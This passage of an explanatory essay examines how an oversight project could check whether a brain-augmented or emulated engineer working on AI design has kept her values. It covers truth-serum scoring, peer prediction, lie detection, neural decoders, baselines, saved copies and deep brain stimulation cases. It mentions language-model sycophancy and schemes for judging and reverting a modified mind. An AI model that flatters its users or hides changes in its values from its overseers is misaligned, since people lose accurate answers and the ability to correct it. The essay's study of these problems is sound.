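Both respondents do better by telling the truth, even though the people running the survey don't know what either of them thinks. Paying people to agree with the majority would instead tempt anyone with an unusual opinion to hide it.

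*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the assumptions behind Prelec's proof. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how opinions are spread and regard all respondents as interchangeable. Once you know how opinions are actually spread, you must learn nothing more about one person's opinion from another's. The group must be large. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that some dishonest equilibria give respondents scores at least as high. For example, if everyone swapped yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, the scores would stay the same.

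### Results with foils, coins and prejudices

Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised, when a third of the items were invented. In one experiment with 117 students, those on a flat fee claimed to recognise 24% of the invented items, and those paid by the truth serum claimed 13%. Offering an extra 25 cents for every item they said they recognised raised the figure to 55% for the flat-fee group but only to 16% for the truth-serum group. In a further experiment, people who received the truth-serum payments without any explanation claimed fewer invented items as they went along, so the scoring itself seems to have had an effect.

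Even when paid under the truth serum, many students claimed to recognise three of the invented items. More than half (54%) claimed to recognise "interjunction" as a term from language arts, and the other two items were made-up films with titles close to real ones. Weaver and Prelec think these students sincerely believed they knew the items. If so, paying them to be honest couldn't correct their answers.

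In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Tails made up 43% of the reported flips without the truth serum and 47% with it, so the serum removed a little over half of the apparent cheating. Fear of being caught may explain some of this reduction, because the researchers told people that an algorithm would measure their honesty but didn't show them any scores. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people the scores brought no significant further improvement.

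Results are less encouraging for questions about attitudes. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, gave 877 people ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They predicted that the truth serum would make people admit to more prejudice, but people admitted to less. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average was 25.0 with ordinary payment and about 23 with the truth serum (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations). Perhaps people gave more respectable answers because they expected scrutiny, or perhaps they thought harder and found that they disagreed with the statements. Neville and Williams couldn't tell which, because prejudice, unlike coins, has no answer key.

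The bonus also has to be worth more than what the person gains by lying. In Weaver and Prelec's laboratory experiment, claiming to recognise everything would have earned a typical person another $4.17, while an honest person could expect about $8.33 from the bonus. If the engineer is lying to gain influence over the design of AI, it is hard to think of a bonus that would persuade her to tell the truth.

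### Scoring one person against another

Peer prediction is another method with the same aim. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it for feedback such as product reviews (*Eliciting Informative Feedback*, 2004). In their example, half of all products are good, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A buyer who has just had a bad experience should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good experience, so paying her to match the next review would encourage her to lie.

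Miller and colleagues would instead use her review to calculate how likely the next buyer is to report each kind of experience. Her score is the logarithm of the probability they calculated for the experience the next buyer then reports. After a bad experience, her average score is −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she claims a good one, so she scores higher on average by being honest.

A buyer benefits from honesty only if the next buyer is honest too. If every buyer always reported a good experience, each would score about −0.34, which is better than any of them could expect from honesty, and no one would gain by being the first to stop. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) reports that people told the truth in some experiments on these methods but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

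The organisers of a peer-prediction scheme also need to know the probabilities in advance, whereas the truth serum can get them from people's predictions. Nobody has these probabilities for augmented people's values. The engineer's opinion is also more detailed than a yes or a no. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that schemes that reward honesty when people's information is as simple as the answer options generally stop doing so when that information is more detailed.

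### Scoring people who share a shift

If the implant changed the engineer's values, she will sincerely report the new ones, and none of these schemes gives her a reason to report anything else. They might even reward the change. Suppose all ten colleagues now put welfare first, but each remembers the arguments they had before their operations and predicts that only 60% of the group will say the same. The answer "welfare" then scores log(1/0.6), or about 0.51, twice the best score in the table above. An examiner who treated high scores as a sign of truth would therefore trust the answers most when the implants had changed everyone's values.

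Once the ten find out that they agree, they all predict 100%, and the score falls to log(1), which is zero. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to train language models not to flatter their users, explains why. An honest person's score is the average amount by which her answer shifts someone else's belief about the group's opinions, so she scores zero for an answer that everybody already expects.

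Mixing the ten with unaugmented people wouldn't solve the problem. The proof assumes that respondents are interchangeable, and the engineer knows she isn't like the others. She may also predict their answers so well that her own opinion adds nothing to her predictions. In that case, she can work out which answer has the highest expected score, and it will be the same whatever she privately thinks.

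Gao and colleagues prove a broader limit, taking students who grade one another's essays as their example. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, but anyone can see how long it is. If the students all grade by length, they will agree with one another, and a scheme based only on their grades can't distinguish that agreement from agreement about quality. No such scheme can guarantee that honest, careful grading always earns the highest reward. The implant's effect on people's reactions is much like essay length, because everyone with the device has it and consulting it takes no effort. The ten colleagues wouldn't have to conspire, because the shared device would coordinate their honest reactions.

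Gao and colleagues propose having trusted graders, such as teaching assistants, mark a few of the essays. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the trusted grade on those essays and a fixed reward on the rest. This gives stronger incentives than peer prediction and needs fewer trusted grades. But it relies on the teaching assistant being able to read the essay too, so it can't be applied to the engineer's values, which nobody else can consult.

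### Looking for lies in the brain

According to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, unaided people correctly tell a stranger's truths from lies only about 54% of the time, and police officers, magistrates and psychiatrists do no better. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which parts of the brain are active, seems to do much better. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* reports that fMRI studies of deception often claim an accuracy of 90% or more. But the volunteers in these studies were willing and fairly relaxed, and patterns found in a group don't always apply to an individual.

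Even 90% accuracy would be less useful than it sounds. If 100 of 1,000 people are lying and the test is right 90% of the time about both liars and honest people, it will flag 90 liars and 90 honest people, so half of those flagged will be honest.

The method also relies on the theory, explained in *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, that the truth comes to mind naturally and a liar has to suppress it, which creates a conflict the scanner can detect. Someone who finds lying easy may show less conflict. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* measured blood oxygen in 32 young adults with light instead of magnets, and could identify people who lied infrequently but not people who lied often. The study was small, but an augmentation that improved self-control might have the same effect as practice at lying.

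An implant could also interfere with the ability to lie. Some patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, become tactlessly frank, which suggests that this ability depends on particular circuits. A device that affected those circuits could make the engineer unusually honest about values that the device had also changed.

If the implant changed the engineer's values, she would pass even a perfect lie detector test, because she would believe what she was saying. Researchers can also use scanners to look for signs that someone recognises a picture, such as a photo of a crime scene, but the engineer could recognise every line of her old statement and no longer agree with it.

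### Reading a preference without asking for it

A decoder, a statistical model that turns brain activity into a prediction, might get closer to the preference itself. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) recorded people's brain responses to various prospects while they weren't making any decision. The researchers fitted a model relating these responses to choices, then used it to predict choices about new items and by new groups of people. The predictions were good enough for them to consider the approach feasible, but they claimed little more than that, and they studied people without brain augmentation.

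Predicting new people's choices is the more useful result for an examiner, because it suggests that a decoder trained on some brains can work on others. The engineer then wouldn't have to supply all the training data herself. The decoder could also help with three of the five explanations for her changed report. If a reliable decoder showed that she minded as much as ever when officials overrule a city, while her reports put welfare first, she might be insincere, mistaken about herself, or using a device that garbles her message. If the decoder agreed with her new report, she might have reasoned her way to it or the implant might have put it there, and both would look the same in the scanner.

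A brain decoder has to learn what brain activity means from labeled examples, as do the probes that read AI models' internal states. For preferences, the labels are people's choices or reports, so the decoder is only as good as those labels and is fitted to the brains that produced them.

Suppose, as a very simple model, that the activity in one part of the engineer's brain depends on how much she minds a city being overruled, from 0 to 100:

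activity = 2 + 0.1 × how much she minds

Before the operation, her concern is 80 and the activity is 10. A year later, the activity is 6. The old formula, 2 + 0.1 × concern, implies that her concern has halved to 40. But the implant might instead have halved the activity that each point of concern produces, from 0.1 to 0.05. Her concern would then still be 80, because 2 + 0.05 × 80 is also 6.

The examiner could refit the formula to her current brain, but would need new labels. If these come from what she now says and chooses, and she now behaves like someone at 40, the new decoder will map an activity of 6 to 40. It will then agree with her report because it was fitted to the statements and choices the examiner wanted to check. The old decoder doesn't depend on these, but it is reliable only if the implant hasn't changed how her brain represents a preference.

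### Recordings from before the operation

The project might avoid this circularity by training a decoder on many scans of the engineer taken before the operation, when her reports were as trustworthy as anyone's. That decoder would remain valid after the operation only if several things stayed the same.

The scanner has to measure the same thing as before, so the implant must allow her to be scanned and must not distort the image or the blood flow. The same part of the brain has to keep doing the same job, though a successful augmentation might well move some of the work elsewhere. A given level of activity has to correspond to the same strength of preference. She also has to understand the question in the same way. When she reads "health plan" after the operation, she may think of twenty consequences that never used to occur to her, and the decoder could register her response to those as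 a change in how much she cares about the city's vote.

The examiner can test some of this with preferences that the implant probably didn't change. Suppose the same formula used to hold for snacks, and the engineer rates her favourite snack 80 and her least favourite 20 both before and after the operation. The activity for the two snacks was 10 and 4 before the operation and is 6 and 3 now. The difference of 3 for 60 points of liking gives a new multiplier of 0.05, so the signal per point has halved. With that correction, an activity of 6 for the city's vote means that she still minds it at 80.

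This is better than assuming that nothing in her brain has changed, but it still assumes that her taste in snacks is the same and that the implant weakened the signal equally for snacks and for city votes. If the implant weakened only the signal for food, and her concern about the city fell from 80 to 40, the activity for the city's vote would still be 6. The corrected decoder would turn that into 80, and the examiner would wrongly conclude that her concern hadn't changed.

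More anchors would help if they were closer to the question, such as how she feels about a rude official or a broken promise. But the closer an anchor is to the value in doubt, the more likely the implant changed it too.

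## Comparison with unaugmented baselines

A baseline is an unaugmented point of comparison, such as scans from before the operation. The project could also compare the engineer's answers with her earlier answers, her answers when the implant is off, or the answers of similar people who have no implant. If she were an emulation, it could wake a saved copy of her and question the copy. Each comparison rules out some, but not all, explanations for her new view about welfare.

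### Her earlier answers

Comparing the engineer with her earlier self accounts for people starting with different values. If she already ranked welfare unusually high before she got the implant, the implant did not cause that. But she is also a year older, and people's answers change over time even without an implant.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed 1,599 Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020 and measured how important they considered nine broad values, such as security and power. If everyone had kept the same position relative to other people, the correlation between two surveys would have been 1. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Most of the drop from 1 came in the first year, which suggests that it was largely noise in the answers. If noise lowers both correlations by the same proportion and real change builds up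 steadily, people's underlying values would still correlate at about 0.8 after twelve years.

Some people changed far more than that. The same study correlated each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but a quarter of people scored below 0.47, and one person's ranking had almost exactly reversed (−0.97). The youngest adults changed most, and came to care more about both universalism, which includes concern for people outside one's own group, and self-direction, which means choosing for oneself. So growing older doesn't obviously explain why the engineer would give up control for the sake of welfare.

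Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two German panels that lasted 18 and 26 years. Between 42% and 55% of the variation in values was within individuals, but steady trends over time explained only about 3% to 10% of the variation, so people's answers mostly fluctuated and much less often kept moving in one direction. A single interview before the operation is therefore a poor baseline, and several interviews would at least show the engineer's usual range.

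The examiner should also expect some values to change less than others. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart, and found that the values people considered most important tended to be the most stable. If the engineer cared deeply about a city's right to vote, a reversal on that needs more explaining than one on something she rarely thought about. The evidence on all this is fairly thin. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* found only two earlier studies, the Dutch and German ones above, that followed adults' values over a long part of their lives.

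Preferences about end-of-life care may be a closer comparison, because they concern particular decisions and doctors may have to act on what a patient wrote years earlier. van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, sent questionnaires to Dutch people who had written instructions about their future care. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, tracked whether 5,646 older Americans had asked in their living wills to limit treatment. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports the ratings that frail older people gave six preferences over 24 weeks. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients.

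| Source | How the researchers looked for change | Who changed |
|---|---|---|
| van Wijmen and colleagues | Asked people who had been through a life event, such as a bereavement, whether their views had changed | Under 2%, and about as many were in doubt |
| Lou and colleagues | Compared people's reports about their living wills over eight years | 12% |
| *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* | Compared ratings from up to three interviews | 39% on the importance of extending life, 14–20% on the other preferences |
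| Murali and colleagues | Reviewed studies that had asked patients at least twice | At least half the patients in 10 of the 25 studies |

The lowest figures come from asking people whether they had changed, and the higher ones from asking the original question again. The samples also differed, since van Wijmen and colleagues' respondents had joined associations that campaign on these issues or provide the documents, and most patients in the review were much sicker. Still, the gap is a reason not to rely on the engineer's own statement that her values haven't changed.

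Murali and colleagues also found that, among the better studies, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answer at least once. Someone who answers twelve times has more chances to give a different answer than someone who answers twice. If the project interviews the engineer every month and her unaugmented colleagues once a year, and counts everyone who ever changed an answer, she will look less stable even if the implant has not affected her preferences. The timing of the interviews matters too, because patients' wishes changed with their health, their mood and what they understood about their illness.

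### When the scale changes its meaning

Comparing old and new answers also assumes that the question still means the same thing to the augmented person. Researchers who study quality of life know that this assumption often fails, and they call the problem response shift. A patient might rate her pain at 7 out of 10, go through something far worse, and later rate the original pain at 4 because she has learned what a 10 feels like. Response shift can also happen because a word such as "health" comes to cover more than it used to, or because the patient now cares about different parts of her life.

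Suppose the engineer rated the importance of people's control over decisions at 80 before her operation and rates it at 60 now. She may care less about it, or she may care just as much but give it a lower number because she has thought of several things that matter even more. She may also mean something different by "control" if she now counts a vote by badly informed residents as only partial control.

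The usual remedy is the "then-test". After treatment, the patient rates how she is now and re-rates how she was before, using her present understanding of the scale. The gap between the re-rating and the original rating estimates the response shift, and the gap between the re-rating and the present rating estimates the real change. Under this test, the engineer's 20-point drop counts entirely as a change in how she uses the scale if she now rates her earlier self at 60, and entirely as a change in her values if she rates her earlier self at 80.

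The then-test relies on the engineer's memory of how much she used to care, and people tend to reconstruct such memories from how they feel now and how they think they have changed. A patient who expects an operation to have helped may remember being worse beforehand than she was. Similarly, the engineer may believe that the implant only made her thinking clearer, conclude that she must always have felt roughly as she does now, and rate how much she used to care at 60. An examiner would then conclude that her use of the scale had changed, when in fact her values had changed and she had misremembered her earlier ones. The volunteers who defended opinions they had never held show how easily this could happen.

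Quality-of-life researchers have another reason to correct for response shift, but it doesn't apply to the engineer. When they want to know whether a drug reduced a patient's symptoms, a change in what the patient cares about obscures the drug's effect. The examiner is trying to detect such a change in the engineer, so a correction that removed it would be useless.

It is better to have the augmented person rate fixed descriptions along with her own views. One description might be of a mayor who ignores a vote about a bus stop but respects every vote about schools. If she rated the mayor's respect for residents' control at 80 before the operation and 60 after it, her use of the scale has probably shifted by about 20 points. If she still rates the mayor at 80, a drop in the rating of her own views needs another explanation. Yes-or-no questions about particular cities avoid the scale, though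 she may still infer more from a case than she did before the operation.

### The same person with the implant off

When an engineer answers the same questions with an implant on and then off, their age, job and memories stay the same, so these can't explain any difference in the answers. This comparison is easy when the augmentation is an AI assistant, but impossible when it is edited genes.

Suppose a woman's readiness to trade control for welfare was 50 before her implant operation and is 70 now. If she returns to 50 with the implant off, her new view depends on the implant's present activity. The implant may be dulling a feeling, or she may need it to follow the argument. If she stays at 70, she may have learned something that she still understands without help. But a year of stimulation could also have changed her brain lastingly, or she may have defended the view so often that she now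 holds it even with the implant off.

The project could distinguish some of these possibilities by having her write out her reasons with the implant on and read them with it off. If she had returned to 50 and reading her reasons brings her back to 70, the reasons probably explain the change. If she understands them but stays at 50, the implant must have contributed something besides the reasons. If she can't follow them, the examiner still can't tell which possibility is right.

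Switching the implant off may not return her to her earlier state either. Some effects may take weeks to wear off, and a brain that has grown used to the implant may for a while work worse without it than it did before the operation. Evaluators should therefore compare her answers with the implant off to those she gave before the operation, ideally on questions that nobody expects the implant to have affected. It would also help if she didn't know whether the implant was on, because she may answer as she thinks she ought to in each state. Keeping her unaware might be feasible with a weak device, but anyone whose intelligence had just dropped sharply would surely notice.

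The comparison becomes a dispute when a person, in each state, rejects the preferences they have in the other. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* (Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu, 2015) describes a hypothetical woman with anorexia who validly consents to brain stimulation. During stimulation, she welcomes the change in her desires and asks for more. When it stops and the effects wear off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent.

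One argument for listening to the patient while the stimulation is on is that her refusal comes from her illness. Other researchers have argued that the overriding importance some patients place on being thin is pathological because it is so closely tied to the diagnosis. Maslen and colleagues repeat the philosopher Jillian Craigie's reply that this begs the question, because whoever included that attitude in the diagnosis had already assumed it was pathological. The argument is weaker still for the engineer, who wasn't ill. Anyone defending the preferences she states with the implant on would have to argue that she reasons better in that state. Better reasoning is a good reason to trust her predictions about a health plan, but it doesn't show that she still gives the residents' vote the same weight.

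The argument for relying on the off state is that nothing artificial is then acting on the woman's desires. Stimulating the brain's reward system might make her want to continue the stimulation without valuing its effects, so Maslen and colleagues warn against treating that wish as an expression of her deeper values. But switching off the current doesn't necessarily reveal a single real self. Even without a device, patients with anorexia often move between wanting to eat and gain weight and panicking at the idea. And if the engineer can't follow the reasons for her new view when she is in the off state, her objection to it may only reflect a failure to understand.

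Maslen and colleagues would not automatically defer to the patient's preferences in either state. They recommend that doctors look at the pattern and stability of her preferences over time, both on and off stimulation, and encourage her to reflect on the changes in both states. That seems right for treatment, where doctors and patient have time to talk. It is a flawed test of the engineer's values, because giving weight to stability or to hours spent in each state would favour the implant. A steady current might produce steadier preferences than an ordinary brain does, and the engineer will have spent far more of the year with the implant on. A project could instead rely on what she says in both states. If she agrees that a city may reject a plan with small benefits, whether the implant is on or off, the examiner can act on that without deciding which state is really her.

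### Similar people without the implant

A control group of unaugmented people shows how much answers change because of time, the news or repeated questioning. It is most useful when something besides the augmentation was also happening to the augmented people. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, points out that a patient's personality may change because her disease has progressed or because she is struggling to adjust to being well. Although the engineer isn't recovering from a disease, her new job, unusual status and nine like-minded colleagues could also change her answers.

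Suppose researchers ask augmented people and a control group the same 100 questions at the start and end of a year. In the augmented group 18% of answers change, and in the control group 11% do. If the groups are otherwise alike, the augmentation's net effect is the difference of 7 percentage points. But it may have caused more than 7 of the 18 changes in every 100 answers, even all 18, because it may also have prevented some changes that would normally have happened.

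The excess could also be luck if the groups are small. Suppose each has ten people, whose rates of change typically differ from their group's average by 10 points. The difference between the two groups would then typically be off by almost 5 points, so an excess of 7 points wouldn't be very surprising even if the augmentation did nothing. Asking each person more questions would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few people.

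Even a precise excess would not show whether the augmented people reasoned better or had different values, since either better reasoning or a dulled feeling could produce all 7 points. A group with no excess may still have been affected, because its members may have changed the usual number of answers but all in the same direction. The examiner should check which answers changed and in which direction, as well as how many.

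Choosing controls is difficult because people who volunteer for brain surgery probably differ from people who don't, perhaps in how much they welcome change. The fairest method is to recruit only people who want the operation and pick at random who has it first, using those still waiting as controls. Researchers could go further and give everyone an implant but leave half of the implants off for the first six months. This would also control for the effects of the surgery, and for people's expectations until the augmented half noticed that their thinking had improved.

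### A saved copy

A saved copy of an emulated engineer, made before her augmentation, would be a better baseline than any of these. It could answer questions that nobody had thought to ask her, it would use the rating scale as she did on the day of the copy, and it would not have aged since then. The examiner could also wake it a thousand times and try a different interview each time. It wouldn't remember the earlier interviews, so it couldn't use them to prepare.

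Comparing an enhanced engineer's emulation with an unenhanced copy can reveal only changes that happened after the copy was made. If the original brain scan missed a structure beneath the cortex that her caring depended on, both versions will lack it and the comparison won't reveal the loss. Ordinary change also complicates the comparison if the emulation runs fast. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* expected a sped-up copy to diverge quickly from the original, since people's values change over ten years at ordinary speed. If the enhanced engineer lives through twenty years in one calendar year, the examiner should allow for twenty years of ordinary change.

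In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposed using saved copies to produce emulations with trustworthy motives. Operators would study copies of one saved version through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Because later experiences might change a copy's values, each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time, and a fresh copy of the same saved version would replace it. Shulman thought such copies could staff a police force or inspect a rival country for treaty violations.

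Resetting would prevent gradual drift, but it would also preserve in every copy any fault that the tests had missed. It also suits short jobs much better than research such as solving the alignment problem, because an engineer who was reset each evening would keep her values but lose what she had learned. Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies adapt to different tasks, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. He also doubted that a large mind's values could easily be separated from the rest of it, so finding out whether two copies had diverged might be difficult.

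Another proposal is to keep the modified version running while an earlier version analyses it, with the power to reverse the change. It comes from a comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* by the reader who worried about a slide into utilitarianism. The commenter suggested that a very old version might pass its judgements to an intermediate one that could act on them, and added that the arrangement works much better if the modified version stays honest with its judge. That is true, but it assumes away insincerity, one of the five explanations, since an insincere engineer would have every reason to hide a change that could get her erased.

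In a 1998 mailing list discussion, Doug Bailey considered a similar scheme, in which a backup would wake every 24 hours to judge the current self (Bailey 1998, *Re: Mind Survival Strategies*). If the backup approved, the current self would replace it as the backup, and if not, the backup would take over. Bailey noticed that the new self could postpone a drastic change until it had passed the check and become the standard for the next day. Finney (1998), replying to the plan, worried that the judge could absorb a new outlook a little at a time, like a person drawn gradually into a cult, and then help to enforce it.

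Bailey's solution was to have the original self judge every later version. But Bailey recognised that the original might not understand what was good about a much later self, and could permanently limit its development. Hanson (1998) added that a day is too short to tell whether a change was good, while reversing it after a month is disruptive because friends, colleagues and customers have been dealing with the new version. The engineer would have the same problem after a year, because other people would have built on her designs and restoring the saved copy wouldn't undo that.

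### Telling growth from corruption

An earlier self can judge a change only if it can follow the reasons for it. Suppose enhancement changes 100 of an engineer's answers, 60 because she reasons better and 40 because it damaged something she valued. A copy of her saved before the enhancement understands the reasons for half of the improvements and vetoes everything else. It keeps 30 improvements and blocks 30, along with any damage that the enhanced engineer can't disguise with a convincing argument. If the enhancement is stronger and the copy can follow only one improvement in twenty, it keeps 3 and blocks 57. A copy that approved whatever it couldn't refute would keep all 60, but it would probably let through most of the damage too.

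Finney defended the daily review as a way of committing oneself to gradual change. Finney's examples of sudden change were religious conversions and very powerful drug experiences, which may arguably benefit a person even though the previous day's self would often have refused them. When change is gradual, the previous day's self has a smaller difference to understand when judging it.

The forum commenter wanted some version of the person to be able to edit the whole arrangement, so that it wouldn't eventually become a formality that no longer works. It is hard to say which version that should be. A corrupted enhanced engineer could use this power to remove her judge, but if only the original engineer has it, the arrangement can never reflect more wisdom than she had.

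Teaching the earlier self may work better than asking it for a verdict. The project could wake fifty saved copies of the engineer and give them a year with the same mortality figures, city records and critics that she had, but no enhancement. If forty of them come to put welfare first, better information is a plausible explanation for her change, and the enhancement may only have got her there sooner. If only three do, either they can't follow the argument or the enhancement changed something besides her reasoning. Agreement among the copies would show that she could have reached the new view without the enhancement, but not that the view is correct, because the copies would share her blind spots.

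When people have implants and there are no unaugmented copies of them to compare with, the nearest equivalent is to teach the control group. In the earlier example, 18% of the augmented people's answers changed, compared with 11% of the controls'. Suppose a second control group reads the augmented people's written reasons and 15% of its answers change, with the extra changes going the same way as the augmented people's. Unaugmented people would then accept the reasons for about 4 of the 7 extra percentage points. The other 3 could come from arguments that are too hard for the controls to follow, or from changes in the augmented people's values.

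Those 4 points need a further check, because clever people can be persuasive even when they are wrong. The project could ask the same augmented people to write the best case for the opposite view and give it to a new group. If it changes as many answers as the original case did, the writers' skill at persuasion probably explains the changes, and the 4 points are no longer evidence of better reasoning.

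## Case reports and interviews from people with brain implants

Some people already have implants that act on their brains, and researchers have asked them and their families whether they are still themselves.

Most of these people have had deep brain stimulation. A surgeon places electrodes in a chosen part of the brain, and a stimulator in the chest sends a weak current through them. A remote control can switch the device on or off and change its settings (Leuenberger). Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease, other movement disorders, epilepsy and severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts and rituals such as washing or counting can fill most of a person's waking hours. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, point out that a drug wears off, so patients often decide whether to take the next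 dose when the last one has faded. Stimulation is often continuous, so a patient may well decide whether to continue it while it is acting on her brain.

### Two men with Parkinson's disease

Pugh and colleagues use the case of a 70-year-old Parkinson's patient to distinguish changed traits from changed values. He had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. He began insisting on sexual gratification from his partner. Once satisfied, he was his normal self again and had to face the fact that he couldn't control his unwanted urges.

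Pugh and colleagues judged the urges inauthentic because they clashed with the patient's other values, but their evidence is thin. They assume that he wouldn't have endorsed such behaviour before the operation, and infer from his distress that he still didn't. That is the natural reading, but he could have been ashamed of how he treated his partner without thinking that the desire was foreign to him.

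The case suggests that someone can have an urge caused by stimulation and still object to it. In this account, the man returned to his usual self once the urge had passed, with the current still on, so the stimulation apparently hadn't removed his ability to object. Pugh and colleagues also imagine a patient with the same urges who sees nothing abnormal in them and perhaps welcomes them. His partner would see the same behaviour, but the patient would give no sign that anything was wrong.

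*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who was hospitalised in a manic state caused by his brain stimulation, three years after he received the electrodes. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, had run up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. Adjusting the stimulation restored his insight and judgement but made his Parkinson's symptoms so severe that he couldn't leave his bed, and no setting avoided both problems.

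A man with a brain implant could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward with it on, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. His doctors considered him competent when the stimulation was off, and in that state he chose to have it on. He was then legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

The doctors based their decision on whether he was competent. Philosophers later asked which state was authentic, and Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, compares two of their readings. Kraemer suggests that the man may have felt authentic with the stimulation on and alienated with it off. Glannon sees a case about autonomy, in which the man autonomously chose a treatment that would take his autonomy away. Richter objects that Kraemer's reading is speculative without the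 patient's own testimony. That seems right, and a simpler explanation is that the man may have preferred moving about to lying in bed, and accepted the mania in order to do so.

The man had already lived in the state he was choosing, so his consent was better informed than the engineer's could be. But his consent shows only that he was willing to have the manic preferences again, not that he shared them.

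Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) retell the case in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* and add that the range of usable settings had narrowed as his disease progressed. They argue that a change in someone's character or life story isn't wrong in itself, since divorce and bereavement change people too. They think the important question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. That is a humane rule for treatment, but it could mislead when a patient is manic, since he may well find the mania liberating.

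Few patients have to make such a choice. According to the review *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, doctors can relieve mania by lowering the strength or frequency of the current, or by sending it through a different part of the electrode.

Milder changes may be harder to catch. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two Parkinson's patients who moved far better after surgery and complained of no side effects, but whose families reported harmful behaviour typical of hypomania, a less extreme form of mania. Neither patient knew anything was wrong with their mood, and the problem went away when doctors changed the stimulator's settings. If the engineer's implant had a similar effect, she too might report that everything was fine.

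### Interviews with OCD patients

For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD, six months to seven and a half years after their operations. The treatment was working for 11 of them. The researchers deliberately chose a varied group, and therapists sometimes suggested patients who had had unusual experiences or could describe them well, so the results don't show how common each experience is. The researchers asked whether people felt, thought or acted differently, and whether they had "changed as a person", without defining personality.

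Thirteen people said they had become more themselves, four said they hadn't changed, and one felt less herself. The question turned out to be ambiguous, because two people who both felt they were finally who they really were might give opposite answers, one saying she had changed completely and the other that she hadn't changed at all. An examiner who asked the engineer only for a yes or no could misread her in the same way.

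Some changes did feel foreign. One woman suddenly wanted sex all the time, and said it was as if someone standing next to her had the desire. After her therapist adjusted the implant's settings, she felt like herself again in that respect. But she had also become short-tempered, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this wasn't like her. The woman was the only participant who felt less like herself overall.

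A woman whom the researchers call Janet disliked some of the ways she had changed but thought the changes were her own. She spoke her mind more, had lost friends and was less interested in other people. She sometimes wondered whether this was still her, but concluded that OCD had made her accommodate others and that she was now closer to who she really was. Her case is evidence against treating a person's dislike of a change as a sign that it came from the device.

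Twelve of the participants had thought about how to tell which changes were their own. Nine compared themselves with how they had been before the OCD began. Several asked whether relatives, friends or a therapist recognised their old self in the new behaviour. One man, Adrian (a pseudonym), noticed that he now did things his father used to do, and took this as a sign that the behaviour was natural to him. One woman judged by how good the new behaviour felt.

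These methods are reasonable, but none is very strong. Adrian's OCD began when he was 13, and he had lived with it for 45 or 50 years, so he had never been the healthy adult he wanted to compare himself with. Almost anyone can find some resemblance to a parent. If stimulation can lift a person's mood, it can also make new behaviour feel good.

De Haan and colleagues worry about this last problem more generally. If stimulation makes someone more impulsive and less inclined to reflect, she has to judge the change with the abilities it has weakened. In earlier interviews, several participants said they had become more careless. They didn't worry much about how they had changed, although some of their partners did. The researchers compare this to being drunk, when people rarely see their own state as a problem.

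Participants generally said that their behaviour had changed but their convictions and moral outlook hadn't. They laughed aloud at things they had always found funny, or voiced an annoyance they used to hide. This is encouraging for the engineer's project because it is some evidence that a device can greatly change how people act without changing what they value. But the evidence comes from the people whose self-knowledge is in question, and Janet's account doesn't fit it very well. She said that keeping a friendship used to matter more to her than how she felt about a remark, and that now it didn't. That sounds like a change in how much she values friendship, even if she still holds the same opinions.

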